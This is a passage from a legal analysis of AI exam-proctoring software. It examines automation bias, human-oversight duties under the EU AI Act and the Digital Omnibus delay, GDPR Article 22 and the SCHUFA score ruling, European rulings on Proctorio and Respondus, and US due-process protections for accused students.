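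*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the uneven division of responsibility between providers and deployers. It argues that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement would be difficult to enforce. Context matters a great deal in proctoring. Respondus can explain its Review Priority clearly, but it doesn't decide whether an instructor has 20 students or 150.

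Article 26 sets out the deployer's main duties. A university must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and take measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the provider's instructions. An instructor usually has the authority to dismiss a flag, but may have had no training in reading exam footage. If she has no time to review nine hours of recordings, the university has arguably not given her the necessary support. The duty to follow instructions could matter more. If a vendor's manual says to watch the video before acting on a flag, a university that lets its staff accuse students from the ranked list is misusing the product.

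These articles do not, however, specify how the individual reviewer should reach a decision. If a trained instructor with enough time agreed with every flag, it would be difficult to prove from her decisions alone that the university had broken the Act. Article 14 is stricter about high-risk systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data. It generally forbids any action on the result unless at least two competent people have separately verified it, but the Act has no such rule for suspected cheating.

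Articles 14 and 26 also do not directly address disuse. The Iowa instructors who left most of their flags unread were not relying on the software too much. The oversight duty exists to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and leaving a flag unread mostly protects the student. A regulator might still object that a university that ignores its alerts is not monitoring the system.

### A deadline moved to December 2027

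The oversight duties were due to apply to Annex III systems in August 2026. A week before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. The delay covers the classification rules and Articles 14 and 26. The regulation attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national enforcement bodies.

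The harmonised standards for high-risk systems are still late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one had appeared, on quality management. A vendor that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. Until there is a standard for human oversight, vendors have to work out for themselves what effective oversight of a proctoring system means.

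The new rules will apply to a system on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Proctoring companies update their software often, so the meaning of "significantly" could decide whether a product is covered. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design has changed. Many European universities are public bodies, but people may dispute whether they count as public authorities for this purpose. A private university that keeps using an old version might never come under the rules.

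One duty relevant to reviewers already applies, though the Omnibus weakened it. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure that staff who use AI systems understood them sufficiently. Now they must take measures to help staff develop that understanding. A short course on false positives might satisfy this requirement, even if reviewers who took it then accepted most of the flags.

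### When a decision is "solely" automated

The GDPR already applies to proctoring in Europe, without any high-risk category or transition period. Article 22, as quoted in the Court of Justice's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on her. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, legislation authorises it, or she has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

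A failed exam or a six-month ban would very likely count as a significant effect, but a flag that nobody acts on would not. The word "solely" is harder to apply, because a university could try to avoid Article 22 by having somebody click "confirm".

European data protection regulators addressed nominal human review in guidelines they adopted in 2018, which the European Data Protection Board later endorsed. Under these guidelines, a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies an automated profile without any actual influence on the result. Human oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

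By this standard, an instructor who gives zeros to everyone above a certain suspicion level is applying an automated decision, even if she types in each zero herself. Broward College's process would probably meet the standard if the GDPR applied in Florida, since the instructor watched the video and the dean heard the student's explanation. A reviewer who plays ten flagged seconds and agrees with the software falls between these two cases. The reviewer could have disagreed, but ten seconds are not all the relevant data if the rest of the recording shows the student looking down just as often when the student had nothing to gain from it. The regulators almost certainly did not mean that someone must watch every hour of every recording, so it remains unclear how much a reviewer must watch.

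Article 22 also does not protect students from a human reviewer's sincere mistake. The exam board's decision at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam was clearly not solely automated. The appeals board's demand for evidence beyond the video protected the student better than a right to human review would have.

### Can a suspicion score itself be the decision?

The judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* raises the possibility that Article 22 applies before any instructor opens the report. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets.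 It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who refused to act, and she then went to court in Wiesbaden. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but the court noticed a gap in this protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

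The Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023 that calculating the score is itself automated decision-making where a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's reasoning that treating the score as merely preparatory would risk letting companies circumvent Article 22, and that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The Court returned the case to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

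Proctoring is similar in that a vendor calculates a score, a university acts on it, and the vendor maintains that the university decides. Respondus does not disclose its exact weighting, so an instructor asked to explain a "High" Review Priority would be in much the same position as OQ's lender. According to Noerr's *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score*, the Court interpreted "decision" broadly, so that it can include the result of a calculation. If the ruling covered suspicion scores, an accused student could demand to know how the software had calculated her score, and the score would need a basis in one of Article 22's exceptions.

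Evidence on how universities use suspicion scores weakens the comparison with credit scores. A low credit score nearly always led the lender to refuse the loan, whereas a high suspicion score usually has no consequence. Iowa's unassisted instructors left most flags unread, and California's bar examiners dismissed nearly all of theirs, so it would be hard to argue that either group drew strongly on the software in deciding whom to punish.

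Even under the old guidelines, Duolingo's reviewers upheld only half of the fake flags, well short of "almost all cases". They upheld about nine in ten of the detector's real copy-typing flags, which looks closer to the bank, but the fake flags are better evidence of reliance. Duolingo also runs the detector and makes the decision itself, so it does not have the gap between two companies that troubled the Wiesbaden court.

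Proctorio's suspicion level also differs from SCHUFA's score in that it is not a probability and depends partly on the customer's own settings. An instructor can compare a flag with the video, while a bank clerk has no similar recording to check a score against. The ruling concerns contracts, so a court would have to extend it to academic penalties.

The argument for extending it is therefore strongest where a university ties consequences to the score, for example by sending a misconduct notice to every student who scores above 80%. It is weak where instructors treat the score as a reason to watch the video and regularly dismiss the score. This is awkward for vendors because the same score might count as a decision at one university but not at another.

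No court or regulator appears to have applied the SCHUFA ruling to a suspicion score. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, Hamburg's data protection commissioner discussed what the ruling meant for AI more generally on the day of the judgment, and compared credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions for people. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the case was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22. Earlier European rulings on proctoring therefore had no precedent from the Court on that article to follow.

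### Rulings on Proctorio and Respondus

Student representatives at the University of Amsterdam sued in 2020 to stop the university from using Proctorio. The Amsterdam District Court ruled against them that June, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in June 2021. The courts accepted that the university could process students' data this way as part of its public task of holding exams, when the pandemic prevented it from using exam halls.

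In Amsterdam, Proctorio flagged behaviour, but university staff assessed it, and Dutch law leaves findings of exam fraud to exam boards. This made it hard to argue that the software was making the decisions. But the students were challenging the use of Proctorio in general, and the case did not involve a student accused of fraud, so the courts did not have to decide whether an examiner who simply followed a suspicion score would have done enough to satisfy the law.

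In September 2021, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, fined Bocconi University in Milan €200,000 for how it had used Respondus. Bocconi had relied on students' consent to process their biometric data, but the Garante did not accept that students could consent freely given the university's power over them. It also criticized the information students had received and the transfer of their data to the United States.

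At Bocconi, the teacher judged whether a flagged student had done anything wrong, but the Garante treated the analysis of students' behaviour as profiling and prohibited Bocconi from continuing it. Article 22 may not apply if a person makes the final decision, but the university still needs a legal basis for everything the software does before then.

The Bocconi decision could also affect how regulators apply the AI Act, which uses the GDPR's definition of profiling. If flagging exam behaviour is profiling, proctoring software can never use the exemption from the high-risk category, and that would include the Commission's example of a system that confirms a proctor's suspicion.

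Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner investigated McMaster University's use of the same product and reported in February 2024. The commissioner accepted that McMaster could use Respondus to supervise exams, but found that the university had not given students adequate notice or adequately protected their information. Respondus could use recordings to improve its own products, which was not necessary for supervising the exam. The commissioner also recommended further safeguards for the use of AI. At the time, Ontario had no binding law specifically about AI in public institutions.

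These findings concerned what McMaster and Respondus did with the data, not whether instructors judged the flags correctly. The same is largely true of the Bocconi and Amsterdam cases. Privacy regulators can assess a notice or a contract by reading it, but to assess human review they would need to know how many flags instructors opened, how long they watched and how often they disagreed with the software. Universities rarely keep such figures. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, which may eventually make some of this information available.

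### Hearings in the United States

American students have no general federal right comparable to Article 22 of the GDPR. At public universities, their main protection is constitutional due process, which governs how the institution treats the accused, whether a person or a machine raised the suspicion. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), a case about short suspensions from public high schools, the Supreme Court required schools to tell students what they were accused of and, if they denied it, to explain the evidence and let them give their side.

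Lower courts have generally expected at least this much when a public university suspends or expels a student. Private universities are bound mainly by their own handbooks and by contract law. A lesser penalty, such as a zero on one exam, may not trigger the constitutional rule.

Broward College roughly met the *Goss* standard by providing a video clip and a meeting, but the student's zero stood. *Goss* sets no standard of proof, so the case did not settle how much weight a glance at the table should carry. Institutions choose their own standards. California's bar examiners required clear and convincing evidence and dropped most of their accusations.
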